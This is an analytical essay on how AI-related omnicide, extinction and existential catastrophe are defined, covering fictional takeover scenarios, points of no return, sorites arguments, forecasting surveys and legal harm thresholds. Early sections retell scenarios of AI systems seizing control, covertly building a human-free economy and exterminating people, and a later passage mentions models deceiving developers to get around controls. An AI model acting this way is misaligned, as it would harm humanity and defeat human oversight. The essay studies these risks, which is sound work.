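*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, which is broader than strict extinction because it allows for survivors. It sorts possible cases by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and gives a fictional scenario for each.

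| Who intends to kill | How people die | When people lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy, farming stops paying and people starve | Before the famine |
| States | Automated drone forces retaliate against each other until the war is global | As the war escalates |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting its government releases a pathogen | During the conflict |
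| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds and then carry it out | When the attack succeeds |
| AI systems | AI wins a war, keeps the survivors content and later exterminates them | Before the extermination |

The first scenario is the closest to gradual disempowerment. Robots gain legal rights, enter the workforce and become most of the world's consumers and voters. Landowners find that solar panels earn more than crops, and pollution that harms people doesn't affect machines. People protest, but they are a poor minority with little political power, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the others starve within a few years after farming ends, as a side effect of an economy that no longer depends on people.

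In the last scenario, two AI systems seize control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A large minority of people accept them as a government and help them win a global war. The survivors lead pleasant lives, and many fall in love with AI companions. Meanwhile, the AI systems secretly build an economy that can run without people. Nobody notices, because people no longer have the power to investigate. The systems then harvest all living things, humans included, for materials and fuel.

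These stories show that losing control could lead to extinction, but they give little evidence of how likely that is. A machine economy much richer than ours could feed everyone for a tiny share of its income. In the first scenario, the robots even pledge their earnings to charity, yet people starve. For that to happen, charity, law and politics must all fail to secure this small share. That is possible, since rich societies have let poor people starve before, but it needs more explanation than the story gives. Critch and Tsimerman also leave out falling birth rates, through which a powerless but comfortable population could disappear without anyone being killed.

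### When did it happen?

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that people planning how to prevent a takeover should care about the point of no return, the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before AI controls any government, and even before anyone deploys an AI system that outperforms humans across the board.

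The point of no return is a useful date for planning, but it depends on who is acting and what they can do. A president who can close data centres may still be able to prevent a takeover after a campaigner who can only write articles has lost any chance of doing so. Influence may also decline gradually, in which case choosing a single day is a simplification.

Ajeya Cotra suggests a more concrete milestone in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. She calls AI self-sufficient if it could maintain and expand its own factories, mines and power plants without any human labour, even if a plague killed everyone. Before that point, an AI that wiped out humanity would eventually break down, which is why RAND's study listed survival without human maintenance as one of its conditions for extinction. After it, people could no longer count on being needed. But people could lose control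 of AI before it becomes self-sufficient, or still have control afterwards.

Four imagined cases show how far apart the possible dates can be.

Suppose ten billion people live long, healthy and prosperous lives, but AI systems make every important decision. Governments began following AI advice routinely in 2045 and last overruled it in 2060. By 2075 nobody knew how to run a power grid without AI. In 2090 the world's parliaments vote to take back control, but the vote has no effect.

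People discover the problem in 2090, but it probably began earlier. One historian might date it to 2075, when switching off the AI would first have caused mass deaths, and another might date it to 2060. If the parliaments had never voted, people might not have discovered it, because the loss of a power can go unnoticed when nobody tries to use it. The best protection would be to use the power regularly, for instance by replacing an important AI system every few years to check that people still can. Even the failed vote wouldn't prove that the loss was permanent, since a later attempt might succeed. People who care only about health and happiness may deny that this is a catastrophe, while those who value self-government may think that humanity has lost most of what made its future worth having.

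In the second case, which involves far more deaths, an AI kills nearly everyone but keeps 10,000 people alive in comfort. A pandemic that left 10,000 people on an island would have the same death toll, but the islanders could have children, explore and perhaps rebuild, while the captives could do these things only if the AI let them.

Anyone could say when the killings happened, but humanity might have lost its future earlier, when people lost the ability to stop the AI. It might also have lost it later, for example if the AI originally planned to restore the population and abandoned the plan after fifty years. The captives would know that they were powerless, but not whether they would stay powerless. They could not infer much from their comfort, since the survivors in Critch and Tsimerman's last scenario are comfortable until the end.

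In the third case, AI takes control in 2050 and people overthrow it in 2150. The Sienickis would not call this permanent disempowerment, because people recover their influence. On Greaves's definition, the takeover could still have been an existential catastrophe, because whether it was one depends on what people could reasonably have expected in 2050.

Like Greaves's observer of a new totalitarian regime, someone living in 2100 could not have known whether the takeover would end. The Sienickis would let her report that people had not recovered control in fifty years, but would require separate evidence before she called the loss permanent, such as an explanation of why no realistic way to regain control remained. If the AI had already sent machines to other stars, people might regain control of Earth with the victory in 2150 and still have lost most of the resources they could once have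 used.

In the last case, AI takes permanent control in 2050 but the last human doesn't die until 2550. As with the regime that ruled until a volcano erupted, the existential catastrophe probably happened at the takeover, even though no one had died yet and the AI might not have planned to kill anyone.

Suppose that, in every year after the takeover, there was a 0.5% chance that a change in the AI's priorities would lead it to let humanity die out, and that people could do nothing to prevent this. The risk in any one year would be small, but the chance of extinction within 500 years would be about 92%. Humanity would have about a 29% chance of surviving the first 250 years, compared with 100% if the AI were certain to protect people forever. A historian in 2300, after 250 years of peace, who had started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should still think there was about a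 22% chance that humanity faced the annual risk.

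## Is there really no threshold? The argument and the replies

People who hand over power one decision at a time may never notice the day they lose it, and a shrinking population has no particular size at which its chances collapse. It is tempting to conclude that no line separates a catastrophe from the end of humanity. The argument goes like this:

1. Harm can grow in very small steps, such as one more death or one more decision left to a machine.
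2. No single step of this size turns a disaster that humanity can recover from into one that dooms it.
3. So no discrete point separates a catastrophe from an extinction or an existential catastrophe.

The argument requires only a series of possible disasters, each of which kills one more person than the one before. With 8.2 billion people alive, the series has 8.2 billion members. Death tolls in real disasters often rise in jumps, since a single nuclear warhead can kill hundreds of thousands of people, but this doesn't refute the first premise.

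The second premise has some support among people who study these risks. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) sees little reason to sort disasters into recoverable and unrecoverable, because setbacks of very different sizes all affect the odds of a good long-term future. On this view, even the 2008 financial crisis carried some risk of premature extinction. Researchers also use "recovery" for anything from regaining industry to regaining a space programme that could settle other worlds. Arepo would use separate categories for things that differ in kind, such as plants and animals, but not for things that differ mainly in size, such as hills and mountains.

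### The paradox of the heap

The argument has the same structure as the sorites paradox, whose name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for heap. Historians usually credit the paradox to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the standard version. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, then two don't, and if two don't, then three don't. After enough steps, we conclude that a million grains don't make a heap. The same reasoning in reverse leads to an equally false conclusion. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain makes a heap.

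The same argument can be made about deaths. One death doesn't doom humanity. If one more death never makes the difference, then two deaths don't doom it, nor do three, or 8.2 billion. But 8.2 billion deaths would leave nobody alive, so the second premise can't be true of every step. The weaker claim that nobody can identify which death makes the difference doesn't lead to this absurdity. Theories of vagueness try to explain how the weaker claim can be true when the premise is not. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, names three of the most popular.

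Epistemicists believe that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can find. In Timothy Williamson's version, the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but the pattern of use is too complicated for anyone to work out where the boundary lies. On this view, some exact number of grains makes the smallest heap, and some particular death or delegated decision turns a recoverable disaster into an unrecoverable one. Greaves's *α* is the share of the future's expected value that an event must remove to count as an "existential catastrophe", and epistemicism would mean that usage has already fixed it at a figure such as 0.7134. That is hard to believe of a technical term about 25 years old.

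Supervaluationists hold that there is no fact of the matter in borderline cases. They call a statement true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its words precise, and false if it is false on all of them. Greaves treats both 50% and 90% as reasonable values of *α*. If everything between them is reasonable too, an event that removes 95% of the future's expected value is an existential catastrophe and one that removes 30% is not. The claim that an event that removes 70% is an existential catastrophe is neither true nor false. Every reasonable *α* puts the line somewhere, so it is true that some step crosses it, but it is not true of any particular step that it does. Critics find this combination very odd.

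The third approach lets truth come in degrees. Suppose "this is an existential catastrophe" is wholly false of a 50% loss, wholly true of a 90% loss, and becomes truer at an even rate in between, so that it is half true of a 70% loss. The claim that one more death makes no difference is then almost wholly true each time, but the tiny shortfalls add up over billions of steps. But it isn't clear where the numbers should come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that we may be unable to say which of two reddish patches is redder if they differ in both hue and brightness. Existential catastrophes also vary in more than one way. There may be no answer to whether a regime that will certainly last but preserves 30% of the future's value is more of an existential catastrophe than one that preserves nothing but may fall.

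All three approaches have trouble with the edges of the borderline region. If 50% is a reasonable value of *α*, 49% presumably is too, and nobody can say exactly where the reasonable values stop.

The philosopher Diana Raffman offers another account, based on how people judge such a series case by case. At some point they change their answer, and at the same moment they reclassify several cases they have just passed. Someone asked every year whether people still govern themselves might say yes until 2075, then say no and add that the answer had been no since 2070. She would never notice the change in the year it happened. Critics object that this explains our behaviour but leaves the paradox unsolved. Even so, it plausibly explains how a society could lose control without anyone reporting it.

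### Where sharp lines do exist

A vague boundary still leaves many clear cases on either side. We can see that a lorryload of sand is a heap without knowing how many grains make one. Similarly, a pandemic that kills 50 million people and then ends is clearly not an existential catastrophe. A permanent tyranny that makes every life miserable clearly is one, and people can try to prevent it without first settling the cases in between.

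Extinction in the strict sense has a sharp threshold, the last death. A sorites argument works only on terms that seem to tolerate small changes, and a single survivor makes "nobody is alive" false. The conclusion that no discrete point separates catastrophe from extinction is therefore false for extinction in this sense. But this point comes too late to be much use in a warning, because a species with one member left is already doomed.

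A single death can sometimes doom a species. Suppose a group of survivors has no frozen embryos and only one woman who can have children. In the simple branching calculation with an average of 1.1 daughters, her line has an 18% chance of lasting. If she dies before having a daughter, that chance falls to zero. If the group had started with fifty such women, losing one would have lowered its chances by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. So a single death can doom humanity if "doomed" means having no chance at all, but there is still no sharp threshold if it means having a poor chance.

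Whether other steps can have large effects depends on how the world works. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an object drifting towards a planet, which either escapes or passes a critical point and gets pulled in. The paper uses this picture to explain an idea it later rejects, that any fairly good civilisation will be drawn towards the best possible future. The picture suits some kinds of collapse better. A population may shrink until people can no longer find partners, or a fragile economy may reach the point where one more failure brings down the rest.

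Delegating decisions can work like this too. To restart after a complete shutdown, a power grid needs at least one station that can start without outside electricity. A country might hand control of such stations to AI one at a time and still be able to restart the grid without AI until it handed over the last one. The last handover would look much like the earlier ones, but only it would remove that ability.

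Engineers and ecologists can look for tipping points of this kind, and analysing the word "doomed" can't rule them out. But these tipping points don't provide a general threshold. Close to one, a good harvest or a bad storm may decide the outcome, so the chance of recovery usually drops steeply over a range instead of all at once. That range would also differ between a nuclear winter and a pandemic.

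### Parfit's comparison

Even if the chance of recovery changes gradually, the moral importance of a disaster might still jump when the last person dies. The usual argument for this comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, which compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war. He guessed that most people would think the opposite, and experiments have since confirmed that they do.

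Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, makes the comparison in years of life. Suppose Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports 10 billion people at a time. Peace then allows 10<sup>19</sup> years of human life. The 99% war leaves 80 million survivors, and if the population recovers within a thousand years, a little under 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> years of life are lost. A war that kills everyone loses nearly all of the 10<sup>19</sup> years, so the difference between the two wars is more than a million times as great as the difference between peace and the 99% war.

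Many philosophers conclude from reasoning like this that extinction differs from lesser catastrophes in kind, not only in degree. Torres presents this thesis to doctors as one of four key ideas about extinction, and points out that it could change how they spend money. If it is right, work that helps humanity survive in the long term should take priority over treatments that don't. But Torres, who leans towards the equivalence view, thinks the difference is "only one of degree".

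Torres illustrates the dispute with a graph of how bad a disaster is against how many people it kills. The line rises steadily until everyone is dead. At that point it jumps for further-loss theorists, who count the missing future as a harm. It levels off for equivalence theorists, who don't, and drops for pro-extinctionists. The size of the jump depends on how much a further-loss theorist thinks the future would have been worth.

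The jump seems to be in the wrong place, even for someone who shares Parfit's values. Torres explains that, on Parfit's view, all future value disappears when the last person dies. But a lone survivor can't have children, so her death takes away little more than the rest of her own life. Humanity's future was already lost, perhaps decades earlier.

### A cliff or a slope

Pettigrew's arithmetic also assumes that the survivors of the 99% war are certain to recover. Suppose instead that a group of survivors has a chance *s* of lasting and regaining everything humanity would otherwise have had. The disaster that leaves them alive then destroys a share 1 − *s* of the future's expected value, and killing them destroys the remaining *s*. If 5,000 survivors have a 50% chance, half the expected value is lost while all 5,000 are still alive. Greaves's definition leads to the same result.

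The chances in this table are invented. They are more pessimistic than the branching calculation would give, because all survivors of a worldwide disaster would face its after-effects.

| Survivors | Assumed chance of full recovery | Share of expected future already lost |
|---|---|---|
| 82 million | 99% | 1% |
| 820,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 5% | 95% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

On these figures Parfit is still right about which difference is greater, but the two differences are much closer in size. With a 99% chance of recovery, the 99% war removes 1% of the expected future and killing the survivors removes the other 99%, so the ratio is 99 to one instead of more than a million to one. If the chance of recovery were below 50%, the greater difference would be between peace and the 99% war.

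The slope is still extremely steep when measured in deaths. In the table, the first 8.1 billion deaths remove 1% of the expected future, while the last 5,000 remove half of it. On average, each of those last deaths accounts for about 80 million times as much of the loss as each of the earlier ones. On a version of Torres's graph ten metres wide, the last 5,000 deaths would take up six thousandths of a millimetre, so the slope would look like a cliff. A gradual slope appears only on a logarithmic scale, which gives the fall from 5,000 people to 500 as much room as the fall from 5 billion to 500 million. The expected-value reply rules out only a jump at the last death itself.

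Humanity might also survive a disaster without ever regaining its numbers. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept Parfit's ethics for the sake of argument and test his assumption about recovery against three standard population models. In a Malthusian model, where land and other resources limit numbers, a disaster leaves more for each survivor, so families grow and the population recovers. In a model where social norms fix family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population permanently at half of what it would otherwise have been.

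In the third model, parents weigh children against income. When workers are scarce, wages rise, so parents give up more pay to raise children and may have fewer. By the model's estimates, a disaster that kills 35% of people could leave the population more than 80% smaller in the long run, though Alexandrie and Eden treat this only as a sign that the initial loss could grow over time. Their firmer result is that the population doesn't catch up after a disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion. If a war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, each survivor has as much equipment to work with as before. Wages and family sizes therefore don't change, and the population stays at half of what it would have been.

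If a war that killed 99% of people left the population permanently 99% smaller, it would prevent 99% of all future lives, and killing the survivors would prevent only the remaining 1%. The people who disagreed with Parfit about the two wars would then be right, even by his own standards. But Parfit's argument covers a billion years, and it is hard to believe that the population would never reach a limit of land or energy in that time. The Malthusian model fits modern families badly but may fit the very long run better. Alexandrie and Eden mention that its limits could return because evolution favours people who want large families. Even if the population recovered, the future might not be as good. *Population After a Catastrophe*, a report on the long-term effects of near-extinctions, warns that the survivors' civilisation might be less resilient and might lock in worse values.

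### Who rejects the slope

Equivalence theorists don't count the missing future at all, so they see neither a cliff nor a slope. For them, killing the last 5,000 people is about as bad as killing any other 5,000. It might be somewhat worse, because people who know that everything is ending could suffer a despair that other disasters don't cause. Torres finds an early description of this despair in Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, whose narrator outlives everyone else in a pandemic. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* describes a related view with a slightly wider scope. It would count the deaths of everyone alive at an extinction a century from now, including people not yet born today, but not the loss of the generations who would have followed.

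Such views rest on the principle that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for nobody. Parfit (2017) called this principle "deeply mistaken", though not obviously so. Mogensen gives a reason to doubt that the deaths are all that matters. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young, but extinction would leave nobody to outlive them.

Another objection is that a chance of loss isn't a loss. Suppose a tyrant will toss a coin to decide whether a prisoner lives. Before the toss, her life expectancy has roughly halved, but if she wins, she won't have lost half her life. Similarly, if the 5,000 survivors flourish, humanity won't have lost its future. This is a fair point about how to describe the disaster afterwards, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to prevent one, who knows only the chances.

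Pettigrew objects to expected value itself, because it leaves out people's attitudes to risk. One simple way to represent caution is to square the chance of the better outcome. The loss is still gradual, but more of it comes early. A 50% chance of survival is then worth only a quarter of the future's value, so three-quarters of the loss has already happened when 5,000 people remain.

Caution can also count against survival. Pettigrew includes a future in which billions of people live in misery for a billion years, perhaps enslaved to a small oligarchy. Efforts to secure a long and happy future may also make this one slightly more likely, and a sufficiently cautious person might prefer extinction to that risk. Pettigrew expects many readers to find this conclusion troubling and examines ways to resist it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has the opposite intuition. According to *Can We Explain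 the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025), McMahan feels that extinction is the worst of all practically possible outcomes, though he doesn't insist that everyone else should feel the same.

One kind of further loss does occur at the last death. The German philosopher Günther Anders wrote that extinction would make the dead die a second time, because nobody would remember them. A lone survivor could still remember them, so this loss would not be complete until she died. Someone who cares a great deal about being remembered could therefore accept that the other losses build up gradually and still see a small threshold at the last death.

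### Which thresholds are missing

Human extinction has a sharp definition if only *Homo sapiens* counts, but not if successors count too. There is no fixed amount of harm beyond which extinction follows, though some disasters may have a tipping point. There is also no natural threshold for how much of the future must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential.

Even permanence needs a threshold, though it looks sharper because a loss that can never be reversed is plainly different from one that can. Physics always leaves some minute chance of reversal, so any usable test has to specify how small a chance is small enough. Better evidence could show how many people would need to survive a nuclear winter to have an even chance of recovering, but not whether an even chance is low enough to call the disaster existential.

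## The numbers that forecasters, laws and companies use instead

People who run forecasting contests, enforce laws or decide whether to release AI models eventually need a yes or no on whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe, so they choose a numerical cut-off. One cut-off now in law is 51 people dead or seriously injured, and another is the death of everyone. People use "catastrophic" and "existential" for numbers all along that range.

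### A tenth of humanity, or all but 5,000 people

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 forecasters. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting political and economic events a year or two ahead. From June to October they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

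In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, says the organisers split existential catastrophe into two types. One was extinction, which they defined broadly enough to include any fall in world population below 5,000. The other was the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

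Neither of the tournament's categories, catastrophe and extinction, is the same as existential catastrophe in Bostrom's or Ord's sense. A plague that killed 99% of people would count in the tournament as a catastrophe but not an extinction, whether or not the survivors ever rebuilt.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for 2100. The last column shows the first figure divided by the second.

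| Cause and forecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |

Which danger ranks higher depends on the cut-off. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. This fits RAND's conclusion that some people would probably survive even if every warhead were used.

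The cut-off matters more over short periods. For AI by 2030, the experts' two medians were 0.35% and 0.02%, a ratio of about 18, and the superforecasters' were 0.01% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 100. Presumably they expected an AI able to kill almost everyone to take longer to arrive than one able to contribute to a terrible war or pandemic.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The 20% of AI experts who were best at this gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, far below the 3% for all AI experts. But that group had only five people, and predicting other forecasters is a different skill from predicting AI. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters thought.

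Recent AI progress gives more reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had. In the tournament itself, superforecasters expected an AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

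Forecasts of how many people AI will kill are connected to forecasts of how fast it will improve, though someone can be wrong about the second and right about the first. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 1% on the assumption that AI could fully substitute for human labour by 2070, compared with 0.225% for the same people without that assumption. The follow-up question also dropped the cut-off of 5,000 and referred simply to "human extinction", so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assumption.

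### Twenty per cent or 0.12 per cent

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that after eight weeks of reading and argument, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

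The study counted two things as an existential catastrophe, human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse was unrecoverable if either of these conditions began before 2100 and then held continuously for at least a million years:

- the world's annual economic output stayed below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars
- the human population stayed below 1 million.

World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the first condition describes an economy less than 1% of that size. A million years is roughly three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. The definition is exact, but nobody will ever be able to check the result. It also depends on whether humanity actually recovers, so a society that lived below both limits for 900,000 years and then rebuilt would not count. Ord's definition depends on whether humanity still could recover.

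The organisers wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition, but they couldn't write a satisfactory test for a permanent dystopia or for the destruction of humanity's potential. As a result, their definition excludes most takeovers that people survive. An AI might seize control, run a booming economy and keep many millions of people alive, and this would not count as an existential catastrophe in the study. One critic thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk from AI takeover.

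The worried participants seem to have been thinking of something more lethal. Their median forecasts for 2100 were 12% for an AI causing extinction intentionally, 3% for an AI causing it unintentionally and 0.5% for people using AI to cause it. But one of them lowered their forecast during the study partly by moving some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover, so a lower forecast doesn't necessarily mean that someone has become more hopeful.

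The same 22 people also answered questions with other cut-offs and dates. The "bad outcomes" in the table are extinction, a 50% fall in population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| What AI does | Worried group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
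| Causes at least one of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Causes at least one of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

With the deadline fixed at 2100, widening the range of outcomes reduces the ratio between the two groups' forecasts from 167 to less than 5. Moving the deadline to 3023 removes most of the remaining difference. The sceptics were more pessimistic than the worried group about one outcome. They gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in wellbeing by 2100, while the worried group gave 2%.

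The two sides disagree about more than timing. The sceptics' 30% is weak evidence that they nearly agree with the other group, because about 20 percentage points of it fall after the year 2200, and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that the dispute isn't only about whether a few people would survive. When the question was about the death of 60% of humanity, the medians were still 32% and 1%, so the two groups disagreed about whether AI was at all likely to kill billions of people this century.

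The gap may not matter for some decisions. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

### Forecasts from 2026

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defines a global catastrophe much as the tournament did, as the death within five years of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period.

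In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by then. Experts who gave lower estimates did not always think AI was safe, as some thought smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity.

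The panel also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters rated this event slightly more likely than experts did, although in the 2022 tournament they had rated AI killing a tenth of humanity far less likely than experts did.

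Without assuming any particular speed of progress, the experts put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, so they thought the smaller event was 31 times as likely. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, over 16 million times the number of deaths needed for the smaller event.

A third definition gives a more alarming result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. For 18 of these risks, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at more than 10% if nothing changed. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.3%.

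Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the study of 24 risks, gives three examples of catastrophic harm: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible loss on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. An expert who expected AI to wreck privacy without killing anyone, or to cause a very expensive cyberattack, could reasonably select that category.

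In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which four AI models make the forecasts. Every week, each model searches the web and submits a probability with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). A catastrophe again has to kill at least 10% of the world's population. The table uses figures from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) to compare the launch forecasts with those of LEAP's experts.

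| Global catastrophe | AIRO's models | LEAP's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' higher figures deserve some weight, but not much. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. Whether an unprecedented disaster will happen is not an ordinary question. The four models' forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 also disagreed, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. And because the models can draw on published human forecasts, they are not an independent check on those forecasts.

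Unlike the 2022 tournament, AIRO has separate questions about human disempowerment and covers smaller harms at increasing levels of severity. A single level might be 100,000 deaths, $220 billion in damage, or a comparable amount of illness.

### Laws and company rules

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This definition excludes a permanent AI dictatorship over billions of people and a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

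Both could still count as global catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The definition gives no number of deaths and doesn't say whether the setback has to last. The Act can leave both open because its main effect is to require a study. According to RAND (2024), the Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks. An official can write a useful report on nuclear war without deciding how many deaths would make it a global catastrophe.

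A law that puts duties on companies has to be more definite. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to happen in one of three ways:

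- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many harms. LEAP's forecasters thought that errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure were among the most likely causes of a harm event. If such an error crashed a hospital network and 60 patients died, it would probably fall outside California's definition, because the model would have made a mistake rather than committed anything like a crime. Escape from control counts only if it could lead to the required casualties or damage. And because the harm must arise from a single incident, a hundred separate incidents that killed 40 people each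 would not qualify. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe could therefore become severe without any single event reaching the cut-off.

SB 53's reporting rules make up for some of this. Developers have to tell the state about certain safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

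New York's RAISE Act originally had a slightly higher cut-off than California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, amendments matched its definitions to California's, including the figure of more than 50 people. The difference between 50 and 100 probably has little practical effect, since a model that could help someone kill 51 people with a nerve agent could usually help them kill 100.

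Companies have set higher cut-offs. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the large-scale devastation it was meant to prevent. These numbers are minimums, so human extinction would also qualify.

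Under its framework, OpenAI also considers whether a harm would be immediate or beyond remedy before it tracks the capability behind it. This takes account of permanence, which a death count doesn't measure. But the harm must still be severe by OpenAI's definition, so even a permanent loss of control would be hard to include if it hurt nobody and caused no economic damage.

### Fifty deaths to eight billion

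The table lists the main cut-offs, roughly in order of how many people have to be harmed. A disaster counts if it meets either the human or the financial test.

| Where it applies | What the outcome is called | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion |
| LEAP's smaller event | Major harm event | At least 50 dead | $100 billion |
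| RAISE Act as first passed | Critical harm | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions |
| One step on AIRO's ladder | AI-related harm | 100,000 dead | $220 billion |
| The study of 24 AI risks | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million dead | Over $100 billion |
| The 2022 tournament, LEAP and AIRO | Catastrophe | A tenth of humanity dead, about 820 million | None |
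| The 2023 study | Unrecoverable collapse | Fewer than 1 million alive for a million years | Output below $1 trillion a year for a million years |
| The 2022 tournament | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 alive | None |
| US Act of 2022 | Existential risk | Nobody alive | None |

The ratio of financial damage to deaths varies widely between these thresholds. California's cut-offs equate one death or serious injury with about $20 million of damage. The ratio is $2 billion per death for LEAP's smaller event but only $100,000 in the study of 24 risks, a 20,000-fold difference. Nobody designed these figures as prices for a life, but they affect which kind of disaster is likely to reach the cut-off first.

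LEAP's smaller event will probably happen through deaths rather than financial losses, because one crowded airliner carries more than 50 people, while $100 billion is about what Hurricane Katrina cost. In the study of 24 risks, financial losses are the more likely route, because very few disasters kill a million people, but a cyberattack as costly as Katrina could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. A reader who takes "catastrophic" to mean mass death may therefore have the wrong event in mind.

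### Are the cut-offs any use?

The case for cut-offs is that vague forecasts are hard to check. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on several of these projects, found early in his career that expert forecasters were rarely held to account because their predictions were so loose. His remedy was to tie a forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that waiting is not a fully satisfactory test when the prediction is that everyone will die. But he thinks we might learn something about the larger risks by observing smaller losses of life or money.

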